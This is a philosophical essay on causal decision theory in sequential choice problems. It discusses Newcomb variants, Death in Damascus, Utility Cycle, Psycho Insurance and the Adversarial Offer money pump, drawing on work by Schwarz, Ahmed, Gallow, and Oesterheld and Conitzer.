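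| | Predicted one box ($100 inside) | Predicted both boxes (nothing inside) |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

The last two rows give averages over heads and tails.

Ahmed's original game has only the first four rows. An agent who plans sensibly starts with the last decision, the bet. Once she has chosen her boxes outright, she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she will bet that he was right. Given that she will bet this way, both choices of boxes are stable. If she settles on one box, she expects $125, whereas taking both would have brought her only $25. If she settles on both, she expects $25, whereas taking one would have lost her $75.

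But each of these sequences pays $50 less than another sequence in the table, whatever the box contains. Taking one box and betting "right" pays less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays less than taking one and betting "wrong". Ahmed thinks this undermines the simplest argument for causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, which is that nobody should choose an act when she knows that a particular alternative would make her better off. He argues that if this principle holds for single acts, it should also hold for sequences, where the causal decision theorist violates it.

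In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz answers that under the principle about acts, an agent should make the most of what she controls, and that she does not yet control her later bet. The better row differs from hers in both acts, so she could not reach it by changing only her present act. Two prisoners who inform on each other are in a similar position, since each would have been better off if both had kept quiet, but neither could bring that about alone. After taking one box, the agent knows that if she had taken both, she could now make $175 by betting against the predictor, but would still bet on him and make $25.

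This seems a good reply to the charge that she chose badly at either stage, but it does not explain why the theory's advice about the same two acts should differ when she chooses them together.

If she must choose a whole plan and has no coin, none of the four plans is ratifiable, so she can only be undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how her indecision will end, she is undecided about the boxes but settled on betting "wrong". If he can foresee it, she is settled on betting "right". Her state is worth $75 in both cases. Since no plan is choosable, Implementation holds trivially.

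With the coin, she has one choosable plan, which is to toss it and bet "wrong". If she is certain that she will do this, she gives each column a credence of ½, and the six rows are worth $25, $75, $25, $75, $25 and $75. Her plan is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more. If she is certain of any other plan, some alternative is worth more. For example, if she is sure of taking one box, she expects the $100 to be there, and then taking both and betting "wrong" would pay $175.

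If she instead chooses one step at a time, tossing the coin is stable at the first stage and worth $75. Taking one box is also stable, and it is worth $125 to an agent certain that she will take it. Schwarz favours what he calls best-equilibrium causal decision theory, on which the agent should pick the ratifiable option that is worth most given that she picks it. She must therefore take one box, and then bet that the prediction was right.

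So the only choosable plan is not implementable, and she instead carries out a plan that was not choosable. The theory departs from the plan at the toss, but Continuation still holds in this game. If she had tossed the coin, her credence that the prediction was right would have been ½, however the coin landed. Betting "wrong" would then be worth $25 and betting "right" −$25, which are the values used to evaluate the plan.

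### Why control can be bad news

The agent who controls both choices does worse only because her box is more often empty. An agent who controls only the first choice can be certain of taking one box without seeing any reason to change her mind, so the predictor fills her box. If an agent who controls both choices were certain of taking one box, she would see reason to take both and bet "wrong" instead. She therefore has to toss the coin, and the predictor fills the box only half the time for an agent who does that.

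Causal decision theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem, where people who take L end up richer because they were offered better boxes. In the present case, the predictor favours agents who have less control over their later acts. Schwarz concludes that the intuition behind Implementation is sound in ordinary life, where being able to settle several things at once is no evidence of what an agent's options are worth.

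However, his defence relies on the best-equilibrium rule, which a causal decision theorist may doubt. At the first stage, taking one box and tossing the coin are both ratifiable. Under the rule, the agent should take one box, because if she is certain of doing so she can expect a full box. This makes good news a reason for choosing, which it is not elsewhere in causal decision theory. Schwarz himself says that a better equilibrium is better only because it carries better news about the agent's options. If she were permitted to choose any ratifiable option, she could toss the coin, bet "wrong" and carry out the plan she would have chosen at the start.

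### What the permissive version preserves

Permissive causal decision theory is Schwarz's name for the view that an agent may choose any ratifiable option. In the notation used for ratifiability, U_P(Q) is the value of Q to an agent who is certain that she will follow the plan P. Let P consist of the act A₁ followed by the act A₂. Schwarz's main result about the permissive view is the lemma that if U_P(P) is at least U_P(Q) for every plan Q, then U_P(A₂) is at least U_P(B₂) for every act B₂ that she could do instead of A₂.

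The proof needs two assumptions about how an agent supposes that she acts differently.

1. If she is certain of P and supposes that she does B₂ at the second stage, she still takes herself to have done A₁ at the first. Supposing a change in a later act does not alter an earlier one.
2. If supposing B₂ already brings A₁ with it, then supposing B₂ alone and supposing A₁ and B₂ together come to the same thing.

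It follows that

U_P(B₂) = U_P(A₁B₂) ≤ U_P(A₁A₂) = U_P(A₂).

The two equalities come from the assumptions. The inequality holds because A₁B₂ is a plan, and no plan is better than P for an agent certain of P. The same steps work for plans of any length.

The lemma must require that the agent be certain of P, since a plan can look best to her only because she does not expect to follow it. For example, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks best to someone who expects to take one box. Once she has taken both, she expects an empty box and no longer wants to bet "wrong".

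Permissive causal decision theory therefore satisfies Continuation. After doing A₁, the agent has learned only that she did it. If she is also certain that she will do A₂, her credences are the same as when she was certain of the whole plan. By the lemma, A₂ is then at least as good as any alternative. This makes A₂ ratifiable, which is all the permissive theory requires.

Stepwise support is harder to prove, because at the first stage the agent chooses only A₁, and the value of an alternative B₁ depends on what she would do after it. Schwarz proves it with two further assumptions. One is that the agent always knows what she would go on to do if she made a given choice now. The other is that if she is certain of doing A₁ and then A₂, she is certain that she would do A₂ if she did A₁. Supposing B₁ then amounts to supposing a whole plan that begins with B₁, and no such plan is better than P.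 Under these assumptions, the permissive theory also satisfies Implementation.

An agent may not know what she would do if she later faced a tie. Schwarz calls a case bizarre if this ignorance makes an act worth more than any of the plans that begin with it. He leaves such cases open, but they are not hard to construct. Suppose a host offers a contestant $6. If she declines, she must open one of two boxes, and he has put $10 in the one he foresaw she would open. She is certain that she will take the $6 and has no idea which box she would otherwise have opened. The plan of declining and opening the left box is worth ½ × $10 = $5 to her, and so is the plan of declining and opening the right one. Taking the $6 is therefore choosable as a plan. But at the first stage, declining is worth $10, because whichever box she would open contains the money, so she is not permitted to take the $6.

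This case is like Plommer's bet about the cats and dogs, except that it works to the agent's advantage. Her selection of a box is correlated with where the money is, so the value of selecting is not the average of the values of the two boxes. Even the permissive theory can therefore fail Implementation if a predictor has foreseen how the agent would break a tie.

### Two Buttons

Best-equilibrium causal decision theory fails Continuation too. Schwarz shows this with a game in which the agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor has foreseen both acts and wired the buttons accordingly.

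| | Predicted the first button only | Predicted anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. An agent certain of pressing only the first button would expect $12 and see that pressing neither would pay $15. An agent certain of pressing neither, or only the second, would see that pressing both would pay $10 instead of nothing.

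Suppose she has pressed the first button. If she is sure that she will press the second, pressing it is worth $10 and leaving it alone is worth nothing, so pressing is ratifiable. If she is sure that she will leave it alone, she expects $12 whatever she does, so leaving it alone is also ratifiable. Leaving it alone is the better of the two equilibria, so the best-equilibrium rule requires it. Pressing the second button, the rest of her plan, is no longer choosable, although her plan was the only choosable one before she pressed the first.

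Pressing only the first button was unstable only because the agent could also press neither, and the first press removes that option. In Schwarz's version, leaving the second button alone is then stable only because of a tie, and the slightest doubt about the prediction would break the tie in favour of pressing. But the example works without the tie. If pressing both buttons paid $11 in the left-hand column, an agent sure of leaving the second button alone would find that strictly better than pressing it, and pressing both would still be the only ratifiable plan at the start.

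Schwarz gives Continuation little weight. He asks why an agent should keep a stable attitude to a plan while she carries it out if carrying it out is irrational. That is a fair question about Continuation, but it does not defend the best-equilibrium rule here, because the rule violates Implementation too. Pressing both buttons is choosable, but the last act of that plan is not.

### Psycho Insurance

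The permissive theory keeps more of the consistency principles, but it may allow an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. In Ahmed's game Psycho Insurance, pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor foresaw the press and pays her $1 if he did not. She can then bet that he predicted her act correctly, which pays 50 cents if he did and costs $1.50 if he did not.

| | Predicted a press | Predicted no press |
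|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed assumes that she will trust the predictor and take the bet. If she also thinks he probably predicted that she would press, she should press according to the causal formula because, given that she will take the bet, pressing loses 50 cents and not pressing would probably lose $1.50. So she loses 50 cents for certain, although she could have kept her money by doing nothing.

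In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz assumes that the predictor foresees even how indecision ends, and finds three apparent equilibria at the first stage. Being settled on pressing is worth −50 cents, being settled on not pressing is worth 50 cents, and being evenly undecided is worth nothing. The best-equilibrium rule selects not pressing. An agent who starts out expecting to press should revise that expectation as she deliberates, and she never incurs the loss. The permissive theory seems to allow all three equilibria. Schwarz counts this kind of case as a reason to prefer the stricter best-equilibrium rule, although it is the one that fails Continuation.

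Schwarz also doubts that pressing is stable. Consider an agent who is certain that she will press and that the predictor foresaw it. To test her choice, she asks what would happen if she did not press, in which case the prediction would be wrong. If she would know the prediction was wrong, she would decline the bet and end with nothing, which is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing is not stable. If she would still trust the predictor, she would bet and lose $1.50, so pressing is stable. Schwarz finds it defensible that she would know. Similarly, someone who is certain that the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is empty does not think she would be surprised to find it empty if she took only that box.

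Ahmed expects a causal decision theorist choosing between whole plans to plan not to bet, because each plan that includes the bet does worse than another plan in both columns. But no plan is ratifiable, and with this predictor, deliberation can settle only where the agent is evenly undecided between pressing and not pressing, but takes the bet. The agent therefore settles on betting from either perspective.

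If the predictor cannot foresee how indecision ends, her deliberation can come to rest with her undecided about pressing the button but decided against betting. If she then decides not to press, however, she should bet. The plan and the later choice both include not pressing, but not pressing is different evidence about the prediction when she decides on it than when it results from indecision. Schwarz does not count this as a serious inconsistency, because the theory never told her that the best plan was neither to press nor to bet.

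In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces such losses to a single asymmetry in how causal decision theorists treat their present and future acts. When an agent makes a choice, the causal formula leaves out what the choice indicates about things it does not affect. Once she has made it, she counts the same indication as evidence in her next decision. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, removes this asymmetry by having the agent assess whole plans. Jack Spencer holds that a rational agent prefers a decision that guarantees her a sum of money to one that forces her to accept less. Rothfus's version satisfies this principle in the problem Spencer used against causal decision theory, but Rothfus also shows that it does not do so in general.

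The problem may not be unique to causal decision theory. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support these charges, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem. If so, the examples give less reason than Ahmed supposes to abandon causal decision theory for a rival.

### When the coin brings news

Schwarz's proofs assume that an agent who reaches a later choice has learned only which acts she has performed so far. A coin toss breaks this assumption because she learns how the coin landed as well as that she tossed it.

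A related principle of Gallow's says that if an agent may pass over an option when she chooses from a full menu, she may also pass it over when she must accept or reject it before going on to the others. He limits the principle to agents who are certain to keep their desires and rationality and to "learn nothing unexpected". In an exchange with Schwarz, Gallow asked whether one of his own cases, in which the agent will always pay to swap the box she has taken, refutes Continuation and stepwise support. Schwarz replied that it comes close, but that an agent who randomises and sees the result is outside the class of problems his principles cover.

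Gallow answered that news of one's own choices should not count as unexpected. He also suggested that he and Schwarz both reject a broader version of Continuation, which covers every act an agent may choose or end up performing. Schwarz agreed that this version appears to fail in Gallow's case. Schwarz adopted the wording about unexpected news but counted the result of a toss as unexpected. He did the same for the end of indecision, since an undecided agent cannot foresee which act she will end up performing.

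The exclusion saves the proofs but greatly limits what the principles cover. It removes everyone who randomises and then looks at the result, and everyone who drifts from indecision into an act. Philosophers recommend randomising precisely for problems without a stable pure option, so the principles would not apply where the question of whether to carry out a choice is hardest.

More of them survives than the exclusion suggests, because a plan can include instructions for each result. Let P be the plan of tossing and then doing one specified act after heads and another after tails. Let U_{P,r}(B) be the value of act B to an agent who is certain of P and has seen the result r. Then

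U_P(P) = Σ P(r | P) × U_{P,r}(the act that P specifies for r),

with the sum running over the possible results. Suppose that after heads some other act would be better for an agent who was certain of P. A plan that differed from P only in its instruction for heads would then have been better than P from the start, and P would not have been ratifiable. So if P is ratifiable, each of its instructions is still ratifiable when the result arrives. The agent could not have foreseen heads, but that makes no difference. She needs only to update her credences in the ordinary way, and her later act must have no influence on the coin.

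The three versions of Death illustrate this. If Death foresees choices, the plan to toss a coin and follow it is ratifiable before the toss, and following the coin is still ratifiable afterwards. If Death foresees the coin's result eight times in ten, following it is worth 0.2 and doing the opposite is worth 0.8, both before and after the toss. So tossing and following was never choosable, but tossing and doing the opposite is choosable throughout. If Death foresees destinations, no plan is ratifiable at any time.

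In these cases, permissive causal decision theory never permits following the coin before it lands and then forbids it afterwards. It seems to do so only if the traveller mistakenly values following the coin at ½, the average of the two cities, even though the coin's result is correlated with where Death is. This answers part of Plommer's complaint that an agent may be content with a randomised choice until she learns its result, because if she values the choice correctly, she should not be content with it beforehand either.

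The argument does not work for the best-equilibrium version, because after a toss, as after the first button, a more attractive equilibrium may appear that was not stable at the start.

### Desire reflection

Arntzenius approaches consistency over time through the value of options and not through plans. His principle of desire reflection requires an agent's present valuation of an option to equal her expectation of her later valuation of it:

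V_now(X) = E_now[V_later(X)].

The principle allows tastes to change. Someone may like bananas today and know she will like oranges tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that in the morning she will want an orange for that lunch. Arntzenius compares violating the principle to having circular preferences. A merchant could charge the agent ten cents today to change an order from orange juice to coffee, and ten cents tomorrow to change it back.

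He relies only on a weaker form, which says that new evidence alone must not produce a violation. To defend it, he imagines a friend who shares the agent's values and starting beliefs but has learned something more. The friend may give advice but may not reveal the information. The agent should surely take the advice. Her later self is such a friend, provided that they differ only in the extra evidence.

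Evidential decision theory violates the weak principle in a version of Newcomb's problem. Mary may take box A alone or A together with B, which holds $1. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has put $10 in A if he expected her to take it alone. She types her choice into a computer and sees what the boxes contain before anyone acts on it. By then she no longer quite trusts her memory of what she typed. Beforehand, the evidential value of taking A alone is 9 and that of taking both is 2. These values become 0 and 1 if she sees that A is empty, and 10 and 11 if she sees $10 in it. So beforehand she ranks taking A alone higher, although she knows that she will rank taking both higher whatever she sees.

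The causal formula avoids this because it weights outcomes by her unconditional credence in each state. If she expects to learn one of the propositions I₁, I₂ and so on, her expectation of the later value of A is

Σ_m P(I_m) × Σ_K P(K | I_m) × v(A, K) = Σ_K P(K) × v(A, K) = U(A).

This calculation relies on the fact that her present credence in K equals the average of the credences she may later have in K. The evidential formula instead uses her credence in K conditional on an act, and her present conditional credence need not equal the average of the conditional credences she may later have.

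The assumption about credences is Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle for belief, which has limits. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, points out that if somebody knows a blow to the head will make her believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat, she has no reason to believe it today. The proof also assumes that v(A, K) stays the same whatever the agent learns, which is true if the state and the act together determine the outcome. For cases where they determine only the chances of various outcomes, Arntzenius restricts the result to information about the world before the act.

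That restriction excludes news from the future, which Ahmed uses to attack a similar principle. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection*, states that principle: if an agent prefers A to B given every possible answer to some question, she should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. In Ahmed's example, a soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. He obviously should buy armour. But suppose a time-traveller offers to tell him whether he will survive. If he is going to die, armour is a waste of money, and Ahmed thinks it is equally a waste if he is going to live.

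Schwarz denies that the soldier would prefer drink on both answers. If he hears that he will die and decides to go without armour, he should think he will probably die from a blow that armour would have stopped, and he will then want to buy it. If he hears that he will live, and cares only about survival and drink, he can settle on either purchase. So no single preference holds on both answers. The reply is persuasive to readers who already share the causal view of Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz expects others to side with Ahmed.

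He also wants a proof that causal decision theory satisfies the preference principle in general. The calculation above proves this for preferences the agent computes by updating her present credences on each answer. It does not cover the preferences she would have if she deliberated afresh after each answer, because each new deliberation may end differently.

### News of one's own act

Suppose that the traveller is about to learn where she will go, and that Death has foreseen it. With a credence of ½ in each destination, she values going to Aleppo at ½. If she learns that she is going there, its value falls to 0. If she learns that she is staying in Damascus, it rises to 1. The average is ½, as desire reflection requires. This is no accident, because her credence in each state is already an average over the acts that she may perform:

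Σ_X P(X) × U_X(A) = U(A).

News about her own act therefore satisfies desire reflection as well as any other news does.

Yet she can be sure that she will regret her choice. Arntzenius presents desire reflection as an instance of Piaf's maxim against foreseeable regret, but an agent can satisfy desire reflection and still break the maxim. Desire reflection averages the value of going to Aleppo over the cases in which she goes and those in which she does not, whereas regret depends only on the cases in which she goes. For this reason, Arntzenius treats Johnny's button as a separate difficulty for causal decision theory and adds his account of deliberation to deal with it.

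The preference principle doesn't help her either. If the answer to "Where will I go?" is Aleppo, she prefers Damascus, and if it is Damascus, she prefers Aleppo, so there is no city that she prefers on both answers. On both answers she prefers the city she is not going to, but nobody can choose to go to the city they are not going to.

She can choose to go to the city her coin did not select. Against the Death who foresees coins, she prefers that city whether the coin shows heads or tails, so the principle requires her to prefer it before she looks, and she does, by 0.8 to 0.2. If the coin is hidden under a cup, she cannot walk to that city by herself, but she could tell a driver to take her to the city it did not select.

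Schwarz suggested keeping a randomly picked box until one learns which box it is. As he noticed, this would violate the principle. He offered the advice as a first impression, and it appears to rest on the same averaging that leads to overvaluing the coin. If the predictor foresaw the random pick, the agent holds the wrong box whichever one she picked, so she has the same reason to swap before she looks as after.

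Looking also helps the traveller who has no such driver. Before she looks at the coin, each city is worth ½ to her. Afterwards she can go to a city worth 0.8, so she should look if looking is free. This assumes that her decision to look is not evidence about where Death is. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) discusses cases in which the decision to look is evidence about the state, and in which orthodox causal decision theory may forbid an agent to accept free evidence. The agent decides whether to look using her present credences about the state. After looking, she will choose an act using credences that also take account of her having looked, and these may lead her to an act that is wrong judged by her present ones. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows that, under plausible assumptions, a version of the theory that requires ratifiability fares better, because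 an agent who evaluates looking on the supposition that she has chosen it already takes account of the evidence her choice provides.

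## How repeated revision can cost money

When Death foresees how the coin will land, a traveller who sees the result and goes to the other city gains by changing her mind. But in Gallow's game Utility Cycle, an agent who revises her choices in a similar way pays $60 every time she plays, for a box she could have had for free.

### Utility Cycle

The agent may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has already guessed which box she will take and left that one empty. He put $100 in the next box (B comes after A, C after B, and A after C) and an invoice for $100 in the third.

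| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | 0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | 0 |

The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and his errors fall evenly on the other two boxes.

| | If she takes A | If she takes B | If she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Predicted C | 10% | 10% | 80% |

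Suppose she sends an assistant to fetch A. Before leaving, he offers to bring B instead for $60, and tells her that C is no longer available. The prediction concerns the box he finally brings. Let a be her credence that she will keep A. Her credences in the three predictions are then 0.1 + 0.7a for A, 0.8 − 0.7a for B and 0.1 for C, so

U(keep A) = −100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70,

U(swap for B) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60.

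Swapping has an expected value $10 higher than keeping A, whatever a is. If the predictor expected A or B, she is $40 better off with B, even after paying. If he expected C, she is $260 worse off. The chance that he expected C is 0.1 whichever box she ends up with, so her expected gain in dollars is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 260 = 10. Unlike the traveller, she does not waver. Only swapping is ratifiable, so she pays to swap.

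The box she ends up with is empty eight times in ten and otherwise equally likely to hold the $100 or the bill, so on average it is worth nothing, and she has paid $60 for it. Starting with B or C would not have helped, because the assistant would then have offered her C or A respectively. Knowing about the offer in advance does not help either. Whatever the predictor foresaw, she would have been $60 richer if she had asked for her final box first and kept it. An evidential decision theorist values keeping the first box at 0 and swapping at −60, so she keeps it.

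The agent will even pay to have the same boxes offered in a different order. Suppose someone offers her A and, if she declines, a choice between B and C. She knows that she would choose C over B, and she prefers A to C, so she takes A. If the first offer is B, followed by a choice between A and C, she takes B, because she would otherwise choose A and she prefers B to A. She will therefore pay $60 to be offered B first, since this amounts to buying B for $60 when she could have A free, which she has just shown she will do.

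Both results come from a circle of preferences. When offered only two boxes, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. This seems to violate the principle that an option wrong on a short menu cannot become right when more options are added. (A diner who prefers steak to chicken should not order the chicken on hearing that there is also fish.) Each box is the wrong choice against one of the others, so she breaks the principle whichever box she takes from all three. Gallow replies that adding C gives her a new reason to favour A over B, since she prefers A to C and C to B. He therefore restricts the principle to additions that create no such circle, though he admits that this does not address the $60.

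### When chance picks the first box

In his exchange with Schwarz, Gallow assumed a perfect predictor and considered an agent who picks her first box at random, with probability ⅓ for each. Suppose she learns that she has picked A, and let k be her credence that she will keep it. Keeping it is worth 100k − 100 and swapping is worth 100k − 60. The same formulas hold for B and C. Gallow concluded that she should swap whichever box she learns she has picked, although "pick at random, then keep the box" had looked like an acceptable plan.

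Schwarz at first thought that, before learning which box she had, the agent should prefer to keep it, even if the predictor had foreseen the pick. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz later concluded that the agent should prefer to swap both before and after learning this.

His two answers treat the random pick differently. If the pick is independent of the prediction, the box in her hand and the next one are each equally likely to hold nothing, $100 or the bill, so swapping costs her $60 for no expected gain. But if the predictor foresaw both the pick and whether she would swap, only two situations are possible.

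| | He foresaw that she would keep her box | He foresaw that she would swap it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | −$100 |
| Swap | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is worth $40 more in both columns. The table applies to all three boxes, so she prefers swapping both before and after she learns which one she has.

Swapping can be worth its $60 price even if the predictor's foresight is imperfect. Suppose he has a true vision of her final box with probability s and otherwise names one of the three boxes at random. The next box holds $100 more than hers if he had the vision, and is worth the same on average if he guessed. Swapping is therefore worth its price if s is more than 0.6. An accuracy of 80 per cent corresponds to s = 0.7, since 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8, and gives swapping the $10 average advantage it has in Gallow's original game.

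Suppose an agent is sure she will pick a box at random and then keep it. If the predictor can foresee her pick, she expects that box to be empty and the next to hold $100, so she can already see that she would do better to swap. If the predictor cannot foresee it, the plan is fine, and she has no reason to abandon it later. So the plan does not start out good and later go bad. Gallow's objection uses boxes filled by a predictor who foresees the pick, but a valuation that is right only if the predictor cannot foresee it. This is the same error of averaging over correlated results that led the traveller to overvalue the coin.

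She still loses the $60, however, and she can see the loss coming.

### The Adversarial Offer

Others accused causal decision theorists of wasting money before Gallow did. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argued that Death in Damascus can be turned into a money pump, a scheme for repeatedly taking money from someone who gets nothing in return. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler trade. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right.

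Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that she expected him to buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box contains money if she expected him to buy the second or neither, so he gives that a credence of p₂ + p₀. For the second box the figure is p₁ + p₀. The two figures add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and by the causal formula that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to him. Declining is worth nothing, so he buys. But whichever box he buys has only one chance in four of containing the $3, so he loses an average of

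$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

An evidential decision theorist keeps his dollar.

The paper then adds an earlier offer that turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the buyer knows that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. She tells him that she will not make Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. On Monday he treats his own Tuesday purchase like any other future event, and he expects it to cost him 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals a Dutch book when the victim accepts each deal on its merits but the deals together guarantee him a loss.

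A more obvious scheme would have been to sell him a box and then charge him a small fee to return it, since he will regret the purchase as soon as he makes it. The paper points out that this fails because a buyer who foresees returning the box has no reason to buy it. The seller therefore needs him to pay before he makes the purchase he would regret.

A change of mind over time can be reasonable, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that causal decision theorists can explain some of theirs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent would pay to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her. Afterwards she takes both, because she can no longer influence the prediction. The buyer's influence over the boxes, however, does not change between Monday and Tuesday. The only difference is that on Tuesday he is deciding on the purchase he had been predicting.

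### Buying at random

The scheme assumes that the seller can predict the result of any coin the buyer might use to choose a box. With an unpredictable coin, the buyer would find the $3 half the time and make an average profit of 50 cents. But the causal formula never ranks tossing the coin above choosing the better box, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory and still loses money. The seller could also prevent a tie by always putting an extra cent in one of the boxes.

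A rule like Harper's does require him to toss, since neither buying a particular box nor declining to buy is ratifiable. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she foresees that he will randomise. A buyer who is sure he will toss would then rather buy nothing, while one who is sure he will buy nothing expects both boxes to be full and so would rather buy one. He therefore has no ratifiable option. This does not guarantee the seller a profit, because a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty will stay away. She does better to watch him and remove the money if he takes out a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause the loss, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason not to toss it, and the original argument applies again.

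Causal decision theorists might also deny that anyone could predict such an agent well enough. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that nobody could run Newcomb Insurance by ordinary means. He imagines an agent with a button that switches her tentative choice between one box and two. She does not know exactly when her choice will become final. Whichever option she has tentatively chosen, the other looks better, so she keeps pressing the button. Her final choice depends on when she last presses it, which depends on such things as an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. Neal argues that to be right even 80 per cent of the time, a predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. The agent would then have to consider that she might be the simulation, in which case her choice would influence what goes into the box.

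This is a serious difficulty for Newcomb Insurance, where the predictor must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for the bet to work as intended. The Adversarial Offer is unstable in a similar way, but its seller needs much less accuracy. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, but the one he takes contains 99 cents on average. People find it hard to be that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. They add that a seller could predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she knew its source code.

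### One person's successive selves

Gallow accepts that his agent will lose the $60 but denies that this makes any of her choices irrational. Gallow thinks an agent who cannot bind her future self is like the herders in a tragedy of the commons, who each gain by grazing one more animal on the shared pasture and together ruin it. Each of her successive selves chooses rationally, but their choices together leave her poorer.

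Schwarz agrees that the total can be bad even if no single choice was, but he rejects the analogy. Herders ruin the pasture because each wants the profit for himself. He argues that no tragedy could arise if they all cared only about their total profit, and the agent's two selves both care only about her final total.

Two people can disagree about what a purchase is worth even when they want the same thing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the buyer's wife receives the Monday offer, and that the couple share a bank account, the same beliefs and the same decision theory. She pays the 20 cents because she takes her husband's purchase as a sign that the box he buys is empty, and he will not take it that way while he is deciding.

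In Utility Cycle, if the predictor foresees a random first pick, the agent favours swapping both before and after she learns which box she has. Her earlier and later selves therefore don't disagree, and Schwarz seems right that something else must explain the loss.

A causal decision theorist might instead follow on Tuesday whatever policy she would have committed herself to on Monday. This prevents the certain loss, because refusing both offers is better than paying to opt out. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the idea promising, but they object that it does not help a buyer who faces only the Tuesday offer and that it can make important choices depend on trivial ones. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading of the proposal, she must take one box because she would have committed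 herself to that on Thursday. If she had not faced the peppermint choice, she would have had no earlier decision to look back to and would take both boxes.

### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

Schwarz's own explanation is that the predictor gives causal decision theorists worse boxes. If the predictor expects an agent to take A and keep it, he leaves A empty and puts $100 in B. If he expects her to take A and then swap, he puts a bill for $100 in A and leaves B empty. The agent who swaps loses $60 because she began with the bill, and she would have lost $100 by keeping it. An evidential decision theorist begins with an empty box and, by keeping it, passes up a profit of $40. Once the first box has been picked, this is Newcomb's problem with different sums.

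Gallow denies that the usual defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is available here. The three boxes always contain the same things between them, so no agent has a worse set to choose from, and an agent who never pays to swap does better on average in the same circumstances. Schwarz grants that the options at the first stage are, strictly speaking, no worse, but the content of the particular box the agent is about to take does differ.

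This seems a good defence of the decision to swap, but it doesn't answer the other complaint, that she could have asked for her final box, B, at the start and kept it. She would have had to make both choices differently to do that. If she had changed only the first and asked for B, she would then have swapped it for C. The same reply can be made about Newcomb Insurance, and it is no weaker here.

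Schwarz also says that the first choice has no stable answer, because he values being undecided between the three boxes at −$160 when the predictor foresees how the indecision will end. That figure seems to be a slip, because it includes the bill in the box the agent gives up. She pays $60 and receives an empty box, so being undecided is worth −$60. If the three predictions are equally likely, each box is also worth −$60, so she can remain undecided without seeing a better option.

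### Whether the theory tells anyone to buy

Schwarz replies to the Adversarial Offer that causal decision theory, properly understood, does not recommend buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate with the credences the buyer has before he deliberates. Schwarz instead requires an option to be best at the time of choice. By that test the buyer can choose neither to buy a box nor to decline, so he must remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to opt out on Monday.

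If she can foresee it, he has no stable state. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, which would remove the problem, but he could also understand the view that rationality does not settle the choice. In that case, an agent who knows that he will foolishly buy a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday to prevent it. Schwarz does not find this very troubling, since the theory never required the agent to buy.

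Not every causal decision theorist can use this defence. On Joyce's view, the buyer should deliberate until his credences settle. As long as a box is worth 50 cents and declining is worth nothing, his credence that he will decline keeps falling. He ends up with equal credence in buying each box, and each is still worth at least 50 cents. He may then buy either box, but he may not decline. If the seller can foresee which box he will pick, the buyer can expect to lose money.

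*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) explains the appeal of playing safe differently. Its main example is the Frustrater, a game by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider especially close to their own. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If the predictor expected her to take a box, he put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. By the causal formula, the boxes are worth at least $50 on average, so at least one of them is always worth more than the envelope.

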